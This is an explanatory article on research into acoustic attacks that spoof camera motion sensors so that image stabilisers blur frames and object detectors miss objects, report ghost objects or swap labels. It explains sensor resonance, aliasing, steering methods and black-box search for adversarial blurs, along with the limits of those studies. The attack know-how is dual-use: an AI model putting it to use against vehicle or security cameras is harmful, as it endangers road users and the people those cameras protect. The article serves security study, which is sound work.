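# Ghost objects and category swaps in object detectors under spoofed camera motion

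## Object detectors, stabilised cameras and three kinds of error

A camera in a parked car points at a fire hydrant on the pavement, and nothing in the scene moves. A loudspeaker near the camera emits a tone too high for people to hear, and the camera's motion sensors respond as if someone had jerked it sideways. The camera corrects for this false movement, which blurs the picture, and the object detector then reports a person where the hydrant stands.

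That software is an object detector, a model that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class label and a confidence score. Self-driving cars use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and security cameras also use them. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Zhejiang University and the University of Michigan, connected detector errors to sensor spoofing, which uses a physical signal to make a sensor give a false reading. The researchers modelled how false motion turns into blur, searched for blurs that made five detectors err, and tried the method on a smartphone in a moving car. The hydrant that becomes a person is one of their written examples. Their printed image shows the reverse, with a person in a clear street image detected as a fire hydrant once the image blurs.

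### What a detector returns

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes YOLO, a detector whose parts are easy to see. Ji and colleagues later tested several of its descendants. YOLO divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell predicts two boxes, so every image gets 98 boxes regardless of what it shows. Each box consists of five numbers: two for the position of its centre and one each for its width, height and confidence. Training pushes the confidence towards zero where the cell holds no object, and otherwise towards a measure of how well the box fits the object. Each cell also produces a probability for every class on the model's list, assuming the cell contains an object.

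A label's score is the box's confidence multiplied by the probability of that class. In an invented example, the box around the hydrant has a confidence of 0.8, and the class probabilities are 0.9 for hydrant and 0.05 for person, so the scores are 0.72 and 0.04. If blurring the image leaves the confidence at 0.8 but changes the class probabilities to 0.3 and 0.65, the score for hydrant falls to 0.24 and the score for person rises to 0.52. The confidence that the box contains an object is unchanged, but the highest-scoring label is now person instead of hydrant.

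If the confidence on empty pavement is 0.05, by contrast, no label can score above 0.05, whatever the class probabilities are. Training in the original YOLO corrects the class probabilities only in cells that contain an object, so only a low confidence keeps bare pavement off the list of detections. If blur raises that confidence enough, the detector will report an object there and give it some label.

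Most of the proposed boxes are useless, so the detector drops every box that scores below a chosen threshold. The model itself does not determine this threshold. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a paper on how detectors handle unfamiliar objects, developers usually choose the value that gives the best mean average precision on test images. This standard accuracy measure rises when a detector finds the objects and falls when it reports extra ones. Thresholds vary between studies. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) exposed a camera to sound and counted detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026), which tests whether models recognise the things they outline, calibrated the threshold to 0.15 for two models and 0.2 for two others.

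The detector's confidence threshold can change which error is counted for the same image. In one of the first trials that Ji and colleagues ran, a slight rotational blur caused the detector to label a car as a bottle with a confidence of 0.439. The detector reports the bottle if the threshold is 0.4. At 0.5 it does not, and the car is missing from the output unless another label meets the threshold.

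Researchers judge whether two boxes mark the same object by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, suppose a box around the hydrant is 40 pixels wide and 80 high, and a second box of the same size is shifted 10 pixels to the right. Each box has an area of 3,200 pixels, and they share a strip of 30 by 80, or 2,400 pixels. Together they cover 3,200 + 3,200 − 2,400 = 4,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,400 / 4,000 = 0.6. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

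IoU is a stricter measure than it looks. If the second box is shifted 20 pixels instead of 10, it still covers half of the first, but the IoU is only a third. A given shift also lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones, as Redmon and colleagues noted. A 10-pixel shift reduces the IoU to 0.6 for the hydrant's box, but only to about 0.95 for a 400-pixel-wide box around a nearby bus.

Detectors also use IoU to remove duplicate boxes. A large object, or one on the border between cells, often gets several boxes that all pass the threshold. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this on the rest. Some newer detectors do without this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes YOLOv10 as training two branches, one that matches many predictions to each object and one that matches only one, and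 using the second to produce its final list. *YOLO26* (2025), a separate paper on the later YOLO26 model, stresses that dropping non-maximum suppression also has the advantage of removing hand-tuned thresholds. Both designs deal with duplicate boxes for one object, so neither removes a lone false detection on empty pavement, which has no higher-scoring box overlapping it.

The labels come from a closed list. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), a paper on attaching statistical guarantees to detectors, numbers the possible labels from 1 to K, and every detection must take one of them. The first YOLO had 20 labels in its main tests. In the setup *FindMeIfYouCan* describes, the model produces one raw number for each known class, and a function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, even for a grey smear that resembles nothing on the list. The list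 has no entry for "something else", so only a low score can indicate that the model has found nothing it recognises.

A closed list of classes also limits the possible errors. The commercial detector that Ji and colleagues tested, part of Baidu's Apollo driving platform, has no class for stop signs, so no blur can make it report one. Open-vocabulary detectors are a partial exception, since they still choose labels from a list, but the user supplies that list as text.

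### How movement blurs an image and stabilisers correct it

A camera's image sensor collects light for a short interval, called the exposure time, and each pixel adds up the light that reaches it. If the image slides across the sensor during the exposure, light from one point in the scene spreads along a line of pixels, and each pixel receives a mixture of light from several points. An image sliding at 500 pixels per second leaves a streak 10 pixels long in an exposure of 1/50 of a second, and 1 pixel long in an exposure of 1/500 of a second. Dim scenes need longer exposures, so night pictures blur easily.

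A 10-pixel streak considerably changes the image of the hydrant, which is 40 pixels wide. Its sharp sides turn into gradual ramps, its colour mixes with that of the pavement, and its outline grows wider in one direction only. A sideways shift produces straight streaks, a rotation produces arcs, and a movement towards the scene produces rays from the centre. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests driving systems that combine a camera with radar under vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational motion blur, and cites *Poltergeist* as the motive.

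An image stabiliser exists to prevent such blur. It measures the camera's movement, usually with inertial sensors (accelerometers, which measure acceleration, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation), and then compensates for it. The compensation takes three forms:

- Optical stabilisation moves a lens element or the image sensor during the exposure, so that the image stays in one place on the sensor while the camera body shakes.
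- Mechanical stabilisation turns the whole camera on a motorised mount, such as a gimbal, against the movement of whatever carries it.
- Electronic stabilisation is software. For video it commonly reads out a slightly smaller window than the sensor captured and shifts that window from frame to frame to cancel the shake.

Many devices combine optical and electronic stabilisation. *Fused Video Stabilization on the Pixel 2 and Pixel 2 XL* (Liang and Shi, 2017) describes a Google phone that used both, and the smartphone in the road test by Ji and colleagues also had both.

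Optical and software stabilisers fail differently when the motion measurement is wrong. An optical stabiliser acts while the sensor is collecting light, so a needless correction blurs the frame. With software that only shifts a window between finished frames, a needless correction makes the video jump but doesn't blur any individual frame. Because this software acts after the exposure, it also can't remove blur that the frame already contains.

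Stabilisation depends on accurate sensors. The stabiliser cancels shake by moving opposite to the camera's measured motion, so if the sensors register motion when the camera is still, the correction itself introduces movement. A harmless version of this problem can occur on a tripod, where most manufacturers advise photographers to switch off a lens's stabiliser because it can produce erratic results when the camera is already still. An attacker can deliberately cause a similar effect by using sound to make the tiny moving parts of an inertial sensor resonate.

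### Hiding, ghost objects and category swaps

Hiding occurs when a detector stops reporting a real object. A ghost object is a detection where no object of any listed class is present. A category swap is the detection of a real object in the correct location but with the wrong label. In their conference slides, Ji and colleagues summarise these errors as "A" becoming none, none becoming "A", and "A" becoming "B", and call the corresponding attacks hiding, creating and altering.

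Ji and colleagues first tested the detector YOLOv3 on images blurred with ordinary filters, and all three kinds of error appeared. The detector's confidence in one car fell from 0.997 to 0.919 after a slight horizontal blur, and after a medium blur it no longer detected the car. In a part of an image where it had found nothing, it detected a person at 0.902 under one blur and a boat at 0.894 under another. With blur, it also labelled a second car a bus at 0.99. They remark that the blurred images in which the person and the boat were detected are meaningless to a human eye.

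Because the definition of a ghost object includes the words "of any listed class", the type of error can depend on which classes the detector has. A letterbox labelled as a person is a ghost object if the detector has no class for letterboxes, even though something solid stands there, and a category swap if it does.

IoU distinguishes a ghost object from a category swap in a calculation. When Ji and colleagues searched for blurs that create an object, their formula favoured a new box with as little overlap as possible with the boxes the detector had already returned. When they searched for blurs that alter an object, it favoured as much overlap as possible with the original box. This is a sensible way to guide a search, but it leaves two gaps in the definitions. First, the formulas set no IoU threshold between the two errors, so a "person" whose box has an IoU of 0.3 with the hydrant's old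 box could count as either. Second, they compare the new box with what the detector found in the clear image, which may be less than what was there. A distant pedestrian whom the detector missed at first but found after the blur would satisfy the formula for creation despite being real.

Some published work sorts these errors loosely. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues tested the detector YOLO11 with a camera that had no stabiliser. Sound physically shook the camera, so the errors came from real motion. They divided the errors into misclassification, suppression and spurious detection, which correspond to category swap, hiding and ghost object. Their example of a spurious detection is a traffic light labelled as a person, which looks like a misclassification by their own definitions. In their example of a misclassification, the model misses the zebras and labels a piece of road "person",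 which is hiding plus a ghost object. Totals from different papers are comparable only if the papers sort errors the same way, so the pictures are worth checking.

Hiding an object is the most obviously dangerous error for a vehicle, since the car may fail to stop for a person or a red light. A ghost object can make it brake or swerve for nothing, which is dangerous when traffic is close behind. A category swap can make it apply the wrong rule, and the harm depends on the two labels. Ji and colleagues single out six classes that matter most for driving: person, car, truck, bus, traffic light and stop sign. A swap into this group, such as a hydrant labelled as a person, may make the car stop as it would for a ghost. Labelling a car as a bottle takes it out of the group, which has much the same effect on collision avoidance as hiding it. A bus labelled as a truck counts as a full success for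 the attacker in the statistics, though it may not change how the vehicle drives.

These consequences are projections. In Northeastern University's *There are ghosts in your machine*, Kevin Fu, a co-author of *Poltergeist*, describes a driverless car that stops in a busy road because it detects a stop sign that is not there. Stop signs were among the hardest ghosts to produce in his team's simulations. He also describes a car that rolls forward because it no longer detects a person or another vehicle, and adds that this would depend on much else, including the rest of the car's software. Ji and colleagues measured the detector's output, which is several steps before a braking decision, and did not carry out an end-to-end attack on the built-in cameras of a real autonomous vehicle.

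## How sound makes a still camera report motion

An inertial sensor measures how far a tiny weight inside it has shifted, and its circuits calculate what movement of the whole device would shift the weight that far. Sound can also shift the weight, and the circuits then calculate a movement that never took place.

### A weight on springs

In an accelerometer, a weight called the sensing mass hangs on microscopic springs. When the device accelerates to the right, the mass lags behind until the stretched springs pull it along. Accelerating a mass m takes a force F = m·a, and a spring displaced by a distance d pulls back with a force F = −k·d, where k is its stiffness. Setting the two equal gives a = −k·d/m. Since the mass and stiffness are constant, the sensor only needs to measure the displacement. It does this through the capacitance of a circuit, which changes as the mass moves.

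A gyroscope chip keeps a mass vibrating along a line. When the device turns, the Coriolis effect makes the mass veer sideways relative to its case, much as a ball rolled across a merry-go-round appears to curve. The faster the device turns, the further the mass veers, so the displacement gives the speed of the turn.

Any mass on a spring has a natural frequency, the rate at which it swings after a single push. Sound is a series of small pressure pushes, and most sounds barely move the sensing mass in an accelerometer or gyroscope. But a loud tone near the mass's natural frequency makes it resonate, so each push adds to the swing until the losses balance the gain. Most accelerometers have natural frequencies within the range of human hearing, and most gyroscopes have higher ones. Manufacturers choose high frequencies for gyroscopes partly to keep everyday noise from disturbing them.

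The shaking caused by sound adds to any real movement. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues put an accelerometer on a platform that shook it 70 times a second, and switched a resonant tone on and off from a loudspeaker above it. The output was the sum of the true acceleration and an acoustic one. A single displacement of the sensor's mass doesn't show how much came from the platform and how much from the loudspeaker.

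### How a fast shake becomes a slow movement

A mass that resonates at an ultrasonic frequency swings back and forth more than 20,000 times a second, and no camera moves like that. If the stabiliser received this oscillation unchanged, it would have little to act on. But a converter in the sensor reads the voltage at regular intervals, so the sensor outputs a list of numbers rather than a continuous signal. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026), a paper on drone cameras, reports that commercial inertial sensors take tens to hundreds of readings a second and rarely more than 1,000.

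Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and the mass swings at exactly 20,000 Hz (cycles per second). The mass completes 20 full swings between readings, so it is at the same point in its swing each time the sensor takes one. The readings are therefore constant, as if the device were moving steadily.

If the tone rises to 20,005 Hz, the mass completes 20.005 swings between readings, so at each reading it is 0.005 of a swing further on than at the last. These steps add up to one whole swing after 200 readings, or 0.2 seconds. The readings therefore rise and fall five times a second, a plausible rate for a shaking hand.

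This effect is aliasing, and film viewers know it from wagon wheels that seem to turn slowly backwards. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the apparent frequency is

f_d = f − n·f_s

where f is the frequency of the sound, f_s is the number of readings a second, and n is the whole number that brings the result closest to zero. Here 20,005 − 20 × 1,000 = 5.

To prevent aliasing, sensors normally contain an analogue filter that removes fast oscillations before the converter reads them. Trippel and colleagues found that in many accelerometers this filter let too much of the resonant frequency through. A later digital filter can't repair this. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) diagrams a drone in which the digital filter comes after sampling, and by then the 20,005 Hz oscillation has become a 5 Hz one that looks like ordinary movement.

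Trippel and colleagues also found a way to produce a false reading without aliasing. An amplifier can only output voltages between a minimum and a maximum, and strong resonance can push the signal past both. If the amplifier cuts off more of the wave on one side than on the other, the wave's average is no longer zero. The filter then removes the fast oscillation, as it should, but leaves the false average as a constant reading.

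### Why a steady reading gives more control than noise

Noise is enough to disrupt a device, but an attacker who wants to steer it needs readings that keep indicating rotation in the same direction, because a stabiliser adds up the gyroscope's readings to work out how far the camera has turned.

If a false rotation reading swings between 10 degrees a second to the right and 10 to the left at 5 Hz, the rightward half of each cycle lasts a tenth of a second and adds up to about 0.64 degrees, which the leftward half cancels. At 50 Hz, the total never exceeds 0.064 degrees. A constant reading of 10 degrees a second, by contrast, adds up to 10 degrees after one second and 20 after two.

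Blurring a picture requires less than this, because only the false movement during the exposure matters. An exposure of 1/50 of a second covers a tenth of a 5 Hz cycle, so the false movement is nearly uniform within one frame. It will differ in the next frames, and half a cycle later it will have reversed. Keeping the same blur for a whole second of video requires a motion reading that changes much more slowly.

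A constant false reading is hard to maintain because the sensor's clock drifts. A small change in f_s shifts the apparent frequency by n times as much. In the example above, n is 20, so a clock that speeds up from 1,000 to 1,000.01 readings a second shifts the apparent frequency by 0.2 Hz. The constant reading becomes a wave that takes five seconds per cycle, and the false movement changes direction every two and a half seconds. The shift is larger for sensors that take fewer readings a second. *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of 200 readings a second, where n is 100 and the same drift shifts the apparent frequency by 1 Hz.

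Phase also limits the attacker's control. Even with a perfect clock, the constant reading depends on where the mass is in its swing when the converter samples it. The reading is zero in the middle of the swing and largest at the two ends, which give opposite signs. The attacker can shift the timing of the sound but doesn't know when the converter samples. Without feedback from the device, the same tone is equally likely to produce "camera moving left" or "camera moving right".

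### From crashing drones to steering sensors

The first of the three studies on which *Poltergeist* builds, *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), was about disruption. Son, Shin and colleagues exposed 15 types of gyroscope to tones and found that seven resonated. In one model, the spread of the readings on one axis grew to 31 times its normal size. Some of the other eight types may also resonate. The data sheets for five of them list a resonant frequency that the experiment did not find, and the researchers suspect that the steps between their test tones were too coarse.

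They then built two drones with gyroscopes from the vulnerable group. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software used the gyroscope's readings without checking them, and the commands to the rotors jumped between their minimum and maximum. The second drone kept flying normally. Its gyroscope resonated only for turns about the vertical axis, which the drone also measured with a magnetometer, a kind of compass.

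The experiment provides little evidence about attacks from a distance, because the loudspeaker was mounted on the drone, 10 centimetres from the gyroscope. The researchers calculated that a far more powerful source could work from tens of metres away, but they did not test this. The sound made the gyroscope's output extremely noisy and the drone fell, but nobody steered it.

Two years later, Trippel and colleagues made accelerometers report chosen values rather than only noise. They tested two copies each of 20 models from five manufacturers. Both copies always behaved alike, so an attacker could study one and apply the results to another. Fifteen of the models (75%) were vulnerable to output biasing, in which the attacker uses aliasing to turn the false reading into a steady one and then shapes it. Thirteen (65%) were vulnerable to output control, which exploits the amplifier's cut-off.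 To demonstrate both attacks, the team made motionless sensors produce readings that spelled "WALNUT" when plotted over time.

Output control had no time limit, while output biasing lasted one or two seconds on digital accelerometers, whose converters had imprecise timing, and tens of seconds on analogue ones connected to a precise converter. Ji and colleagues chose output biasing for *Poltergeist* and claim control "for several seconds". That is a short time for a drone's flight path, but a detector can err on a single frame, and two seconds of video at 30 frames a second contain 60 frames.

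Most of these tests used bare sensors on a laboratory table, with the loudspeaker 10 centimetres away and the readings available to the experimenters. Two demonstrations used complete products. In one, a sound file played on a phone made the phone's accelerometer report changes of tilt, so a toy car controlled by tilting the phone drove forward, stopped and reversed. In the other, a motionless fitness tracker counted 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes. The experimenters did not need to control the tracker's false readings precisely, because simple fluctuations look enough like walking to be counted as steps.

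Tu and colleagues asked whether such attacks work on a finished device whose readings the attacker can't see, focusing mainly on gyroscopes. To deal with clock drift, they let the false reading oscillate slowly instead of trying to hold it constant, and biased it toward one direction. One method strengthened the sound while the false rotation pointed the desired way and weakened it during the other half of the cycle. The other reversed the oscillation whenever the false rotation was about to switch to the wrong direction. The attacker could tell which half of the cycle the oscillation was in from the device's reactions, such as a motor speeding up or slowing down.

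With the first method, the readings of a motionless phone added up to a rotation of about 1,008 degrees in 25 seconds, almost three full turns. The second method produced 372 degrees on another phone in the same time, from much weaker readings. The study tested 25 devices, including scooters, virtual-reality headsets and phones. Sound affected 23 of them, and the team could control 17.

The steering was limited in some of these tests. One self-balancing unicycle only tilted slightly in the chosen direction, and the scooters had their wheels off the ground. An operator had to adjust the sound by hand, which took 10 to 60 seconds at the start, and correct it again after some minutes. The researchers also note that a moving target would be hard to follow. By their rule of thumb, steering worked at no more than a third of the distance at which they could detect any effect. For the two camera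 stabilisers in the study, that is roughly 40 and 60 centimetres.

By 2018, researchers had made both accelerometers and gyroscopes give false readings of their choosing, but only at short range, for limited periods, and usually with some feedback from the target. A roadside camera gives an attacker less feedback than a scooter whose motor audibly changes speed.

### The opposite of a movement that never happened

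Tu and colleagues studied two camera stabilisers, both motorised mounts. When the gyroscope registered a turn that had not happened, the mount turned the camera the other way, leaving it pointed away from its subject.

The camera stopped tilting at some maximum angle because the stabiliser also uses the accelerometers' measurement of gravity to estimate which way is down. This correction grew stronger as the camera tilted further, until it balanced the effect of the sound. The stabiliser can't use gravity to correct a turn about the vertical axis, because turning sideways doesn't change which way is down relative to the camera.

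Ji and colleagues assume the same behaviour in general form. They list up to six false readings, three accelerations and three rotations, and model the stabiliser's response as the same list with every sign reversed. This lets them calculate a blur from a set of false readings, but it is an idealisation, because a real lens element can travel only a short distance and a real motor needs time to react.

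The attack can still work in a moving car because the false motion adds to the real motion. Suppose a bump turns the camera to the right at 2 degrees a second while a tone adds a false 3 degrees a second in the same direction. The sensor reads 5 degrees a second, and the stabiliser compensates for all of it. Correcting for the real 2 is right, but correcting for the false 3 blurs the image just as it would if the car were parked. Road noise also adds false readings, but Ji and colleagues expect the attacker's tone to be much stronger. That seems reasonable for a loudspeaker close to the camera and less obvious for one across the street.

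### False motion and real vibration

Sound can also blur a picture without causing a false sensor reading. If it is strong enough to shake the lens or the camera body, the image slides across the image sensor. This happened in the 2026 test by Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues, whose camera had no stabiliser. In a false-motion attack, the stabiliser instead moves the lens or the camera in response to a false reading.

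A loudspeaker on the same table as a camera can shake it through the table, and the resulting blur is not evidence that sound affected the inertial sensors. Trippel and colleagues therefore hung their loudspeaker above the sensor. Son and colleagues could not rule out vibration from the loudspeaker's casing, but they argued that it should have disturbed all their gyroscopes at the same frequencies, because all of them sat in the same set-up. Instead, different models responded to different tones, and some responded to none.

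A more direct check for a camera with optical stabilisation is to play the same tone with the stabiliser switched off. False motion readings caused any blur that disappears, and real shaking caused the rest.

One experiment falls between the two. Tu and colleagues used no sound, but put a phone on a platform that shook it up and down at close to the sampling rate of its accelerometer. Aliasing turned the shaking into a slow oscillation in the readings, and the team used the same two steering methods as before to make the false acceleration point mostly upwards. After about 25 seconds, the readings implied that the phone was rising at 74 metres a second, or about 265 kilometres an hour, while it was still lying on the platform. This is also false motion, because the movement in the readings did not happen, although the phone was shaking.

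## From false motion to a blur that fools a detector

Ji and colleagues derived formulas for how far and in which direction a needless correction shifts the image during the exposure, given a set of false readings. They could then test a detector without playing any sound, by computing how an ordinary street photograph would look under a chosen false motion and running the detector on the result.

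### Each pixel as an average

The model treats the mixture of light that reaches each pixel as an average. It divides the exposure into n short steps and averages the clear image at the n + 1 points that pass over the pixel:

B(i, j) = [X(p₀) + X(p₁) + … + X(pₙ)] / (n + 1)

X is the clear image, B is the blurred one, and i and j are the pixel's row and column. The points p₀ to pₙ form a path through the clear image, and the false motion determines the shape of that path.

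A false acceleration to the side, or up or down, produces a straight path. Anything that starts from rest with an acceleration a covers a distance of ½·a·T² in a time T, so a stabiliser that cancels this acceleration shifts the view by the same distance during an exposure of length T. The further away the scene is, the less such a shift moves its image. The streak has a length in pixels of

L = f·a·T² / (2u)

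where u is the distance to the object and f is the focal length expressed in pixels, a measure of how large the lens makes distant things appear. This is the linear pattern. If both axes give false readings, the two shifts combine into one slanted streak. The model uses a single distance for the whole picture, so every pixel gets the same streak. In a real street, a sideways shift of the camera moves the image of a nearby hydrant further than that of a distant bus.

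A false acceleration a_z along the line of sight makes the scene seem to grow or shrink, so each point moves along a ray from the image centre. The radial pattern has the size

p = a_z·T² / (2u)

which is a proportion and not a length. A point r pixels from the centre moves p·r pixels, and the centre itself stays sharp.

The third pattern comes from the gyroscope. Roll is rotation about the line of sight, the movement of a head tilting towards one shoulder. If the false rate of roll is ω, in radians a second (a radian is about 57 degrees), the image turns during the exposure through an angle of

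β = ω·T

and a point r pixels from the centre of rotation moves along an arc β·r pixels long. All three patterns can occur at once, in which case the model adds up the three displacements of each pixel at every step.

The sizes in the table are illustrative. They assume a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a scene 10 metres away, an exposure of 1/30 of a second and a false acceleration of 2 m/s², about a fifth of gravity. The assumed roll rate is 0.5 radians a second, the gyroscope reading that Ji and colleagues aimed for when they measured how much power the sound needs at different distances.

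| Pattern | False reading | Size | Movement of a point 500 pixels from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 m/s² sideways | L = 0.11 pixels | 0.11 pixels |
| Radial | 2 m/s² along the line of sight | p = 0.00011 | 0.06 pixels |
| Rotational | 0.5 radians a second of roll | β = 0.017 radians (about 1 degree) | 8.3 pixels |

An 8-pixel arc is a fifth of the width of the 40-pixel hydrant in the earlier example. The other two movements are much smaller than a pixel and would hardly change the image.

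### Where straight streaks come from

A streak of a tenth of a pixel is a problem for the model, because Ji and colleagues rely on linear blur throughout. Their illustration of linear blur has a streak of 15 pixels. Under the assumed values, that requires a false acceleration of 270 m/s², more than 27 times gravity, while phone accelerometers commonly measure at most 16 times gravity. Their illustration of radial blur has p = 0.1, which requires 1,800 m/s². The 3 degrees in their illustration of rotational blur are much easier to reach, requiring a roll of about 1.6 radians a second.

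These pictures only explain the patterns, and nobody claims that sound produced them. The search for harmful blurs kept the combined acceleration below a bound ξ₁ and the roll rate below a bound ξ₂, which represent what an attacker can physically achieve. In their conference slides, Ji and colleagues name the distance and the power of the sound as the constraints. The simulated success rates depend on both bounds, but the paper gives them only as symbols, so readers cannot check whether a loudspeaker could have produced the linear blurs in the simulations.

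Other assumptions make the linear pattern larger. The streak grows with the square of the exposure time and shrinks with distance, so an object 1 metre away would get a streak of 1.1 pixels. The formula also assumes that every exposure starts from rest. If the stabiliser had already been adding up a false 2 m/s² for half a second when the exposure began, it would be compensating for a speed of 1 metre a second, and the image would slide 3.4 pixels instead of 0.1. Whether this happens depends on how much the camera's stabiliser relies on the accelerometer, and many optical stabilisers rely mainly on the gyroscope.

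False gyroscope readings can also produce straight streaks, through two rotations the model leaves out: pitch, which tilts the camera up or down, and yaw, which turns it left or right. With the same assumed values, a false yaw of 0.5 radians a second shifts the middle of the image by f·ω·T, or about 17 pixels, regardless of the distance to the scene. That is 150 times the linear streak in the table. The shift is about 21 pixels at a point 500 pixels to the side, so the streaks are similar in length across the image.

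Ji and colleagues excluded pitch and yaw because simulating them requires image content from outside the photograph. If a camera turns to the right, things come into view that the clear image does not contain. But the motion patterns they kept have the same problem at the edges. A sideways streak of 15 pixels draws on 15 pixels beyond the border, and a roll brings new material into the corners. In the middle of the picture, where the whole path lies inside the photograph, yaw would have been no harder to simulate than a sideways shift.

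*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, covers printed patches that mislead a detector only when the image blurs. It attributes straight blur to false readings on the gyroscope's x and y axes (pitch and yaw). It also reports that the two axes resonate at the same frequency, so a tone that disturbs one disturbs the other, and the attacker can't freely choose the direction of the streak. The straight streaks that Ji and colleagues simulated could therefore plausibly appear in real images, but the gyroscope is more likely to cause them than the accelerometer.

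### How averaging makes new shapes

It is easy to think of blur as a loss of detail, which would explain why a detector misses things but not why it reports new ones. A strip of nine pixels shows what else happens. The numbers stand for brightness, and the strip crosses a bright bar on a dark background:

0 0 0 9 9 9 0 0 0

Let the image slide so that each pixel averages its own value with those of the two pixels to its left:

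0 0 0 3 6 9 6 3 0

The bar was three pixels wide with sharp edges. It is now five pixels wide with sloping edges, and only one pixel has full brightness. Its middle has also moved one pixel to the right. A detector that has learned to recognise objects by their edges, proportions and shading receives different values for all three.

Separate objects can also merge. Under the same sweep, two thin posts with a gap between them, 0 0 9 0 9 0 0, become 0 0 3 3 6 3 3. The posts have turned into one wide shape with a single bright core, which corresponds to the empty gap.

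In two dimensions, neighbouring things can run together in many more ways. Ji and colleagues saw blur change the outline, size and even colour of objects and of empty regions. In one of their first trials, a heavy rotational blur made YOLOv3 label a red car as a person with a confidence of 0.969. They suggest that the blur had given the car the shape of a person's head. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues similarly guess that objects appear in blank areas because motion may leave regular patterns there that resemble the features of real objects. Both explanations fit the strip example, but neither group tested its explanation.

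### Two faint copies instead of a smear

The sweep across the strip had a constant speed. If the false motion swings back and forth during the exposure, the image slows to a stop at each end of the swing and reverses, so more light collects at the two ends than in between.

In the extreme case, the image spends half the exposure three pixels to the left and half three pixels to the right, and no time on the way. The bar then becomes

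4.5 4.5 4.5 0 0 0 4.5 4.5 4.5

The place where the bar stood is dark, with a copy of half the brightness on either side.

A real swing is less abrupt. If the displacement follows a sine wave between −A and A, the share of the exposure that the image spends near a displacement x follows the arcsine distribution:

p(x) = 1 / (π·√(A² − x²))

The square root approaches zero near either end, so the density there rises steeply. The image spends 29% of the exposure in the outermost tenth of its path (a twentieth at each end) and only 6% in the middle tenth. A constant sweep would spend 10% in each. With a swing of three pixels to either side, and positions rounded to whole pixels, the bar becomes

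1.7 3.0 4.0 3.3 3.0 3.3 4.0 3.0 1.7

It now has two soft peaks with a shallow dip between them. The copies separate more clearly when the swing is long compared with the object. With a swing of ten pixels to either side, the peaks have a brightness of about 2.1 and the middle about 0.9.

In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulate this blur against programs that follow people through a video. They call the result a double-edge or ghosting effect. Ghosting is a photography term here and does not mean that a detector reports a ghost object, though a second outline beside every post gives the detector more shapes to misread. Ordinary out-of-focus blur does not produce a second outline, because it is strongest in the middle and fades outwards.

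Two copies appear only if the exposure includes both ends of the swing. The 5 Hz reading in the previous section oscillates too slowly for that, so it usually produces a plain streak.

Zhu and colleagues fit one whole cycle into each exposure. The image then passes through the same positions wherever in the cycle the exposure begins, so the blur stays the same from frame to frame. This avoids much of the trouble that clock drift and unknown timing cause for an attacker who wants a constant reading, but it also shortens the streak. Under the assumed values, a steady yaw of 0.5 radians a second slides the image 17 pixels, while a yaw that oscillates once per exposure and peaks at the same rate covers only about 5 pixels from end to end.

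The strips treat pixel values as amounts of light, but image files store brightness on a curve that gives more of the range to dark tones. Zhu and colleagues therefore convert each pixel to an amount of light by raising its value to the power 2.2, average, and convert back. A pixel that receives light from a black area (0) for half the exposure and from a white one (255) for the other half ends up at about 186, whereas a direct average of the stored values would give 128. Lamps and other bright objects therefore leave stronger streaks than a direct average predicts. The formula of Ji and colleagues does not include this conversion.

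### Searching for a blur that works

Most blurs only make a detector less confident. Adversarial blur has a direction and strength that someone has chosen to make the detector err, and finding them requires a search. Ji and colleagues' model has four adjustable values: sideways acceleration, vertical acceleration, acceleration along the line of sight, and roll. Testing every combination of just 20 settings for each value would take 160,000 detector runs per photograph.

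Ji and colleagues assumed a black-box detector, meaning that the attacker sees its outputs but not its internals. Access to the model's internal parameters would let the attacker calculate how a small change in each value would alter the output and follow the most promising direction. Without that access, the attacker works by trial. In each trial, the attacker chooses four values, blurs the clear photograph accordingly, runs the detector, and reduces its output to one number that measures how close the attempt came to succeeding.

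For hiding an object, that number is

w₁·S_B·S_C + w₂·‖Δ‖

and the search tries to make it as small as possible. S_B·S_C is the label's score, the box confidence times the class score. Δ is the difference between the blurred image and the clear one, and ‖Δ‖ is its overall size. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much a heavy blur counts against an otherwise successful attempt. The scores for creating and altering objects instead reward the detection of the wanted class, and they also depend on where its box lies.

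Ji and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to choose the next trial. This is a general method for finding good settings when each test takes a lot of time or resources. It fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to all the trials so far. The model predicts a score for any untried combination of settings and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is greater for combinations further from those already tried. The method then selects a combination with a good predicted score, or one so uncertain that it might turn out to be good, tests it, and adds the result to the record.

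In an invented example, the attacker varies only the length of a streak and wants a high score for "person". Streaks of 0, 5 and 10 pixels have given scores of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10. The statistical model predicts 0.31 for 6 pixels, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.15 for 20 pixels, with an uncertainty of 0.20. One common rule adds twice the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives 0.35 for 6 pixels and 0.55 for 20, so the attacker tries 20 pixels next. If the score there is only 0.02, the uncertainty around 20 pixels shrinks, and the search moves back towards 6.

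A search of this kind works best when similar settings give similar scores, but a detector's output can change abruptly, for instance when a box drops below the threshold or is discarded in favour of an overlapping one. The search can therefore miss adversarial blurs, though any it finds do exist in the simulation. As a result, the simulated success rates could understate the errors that the model's blurs can cause. They could also far overstate what sound can do to a real camera, because the search may pick blurs that no stabiliser would produce.

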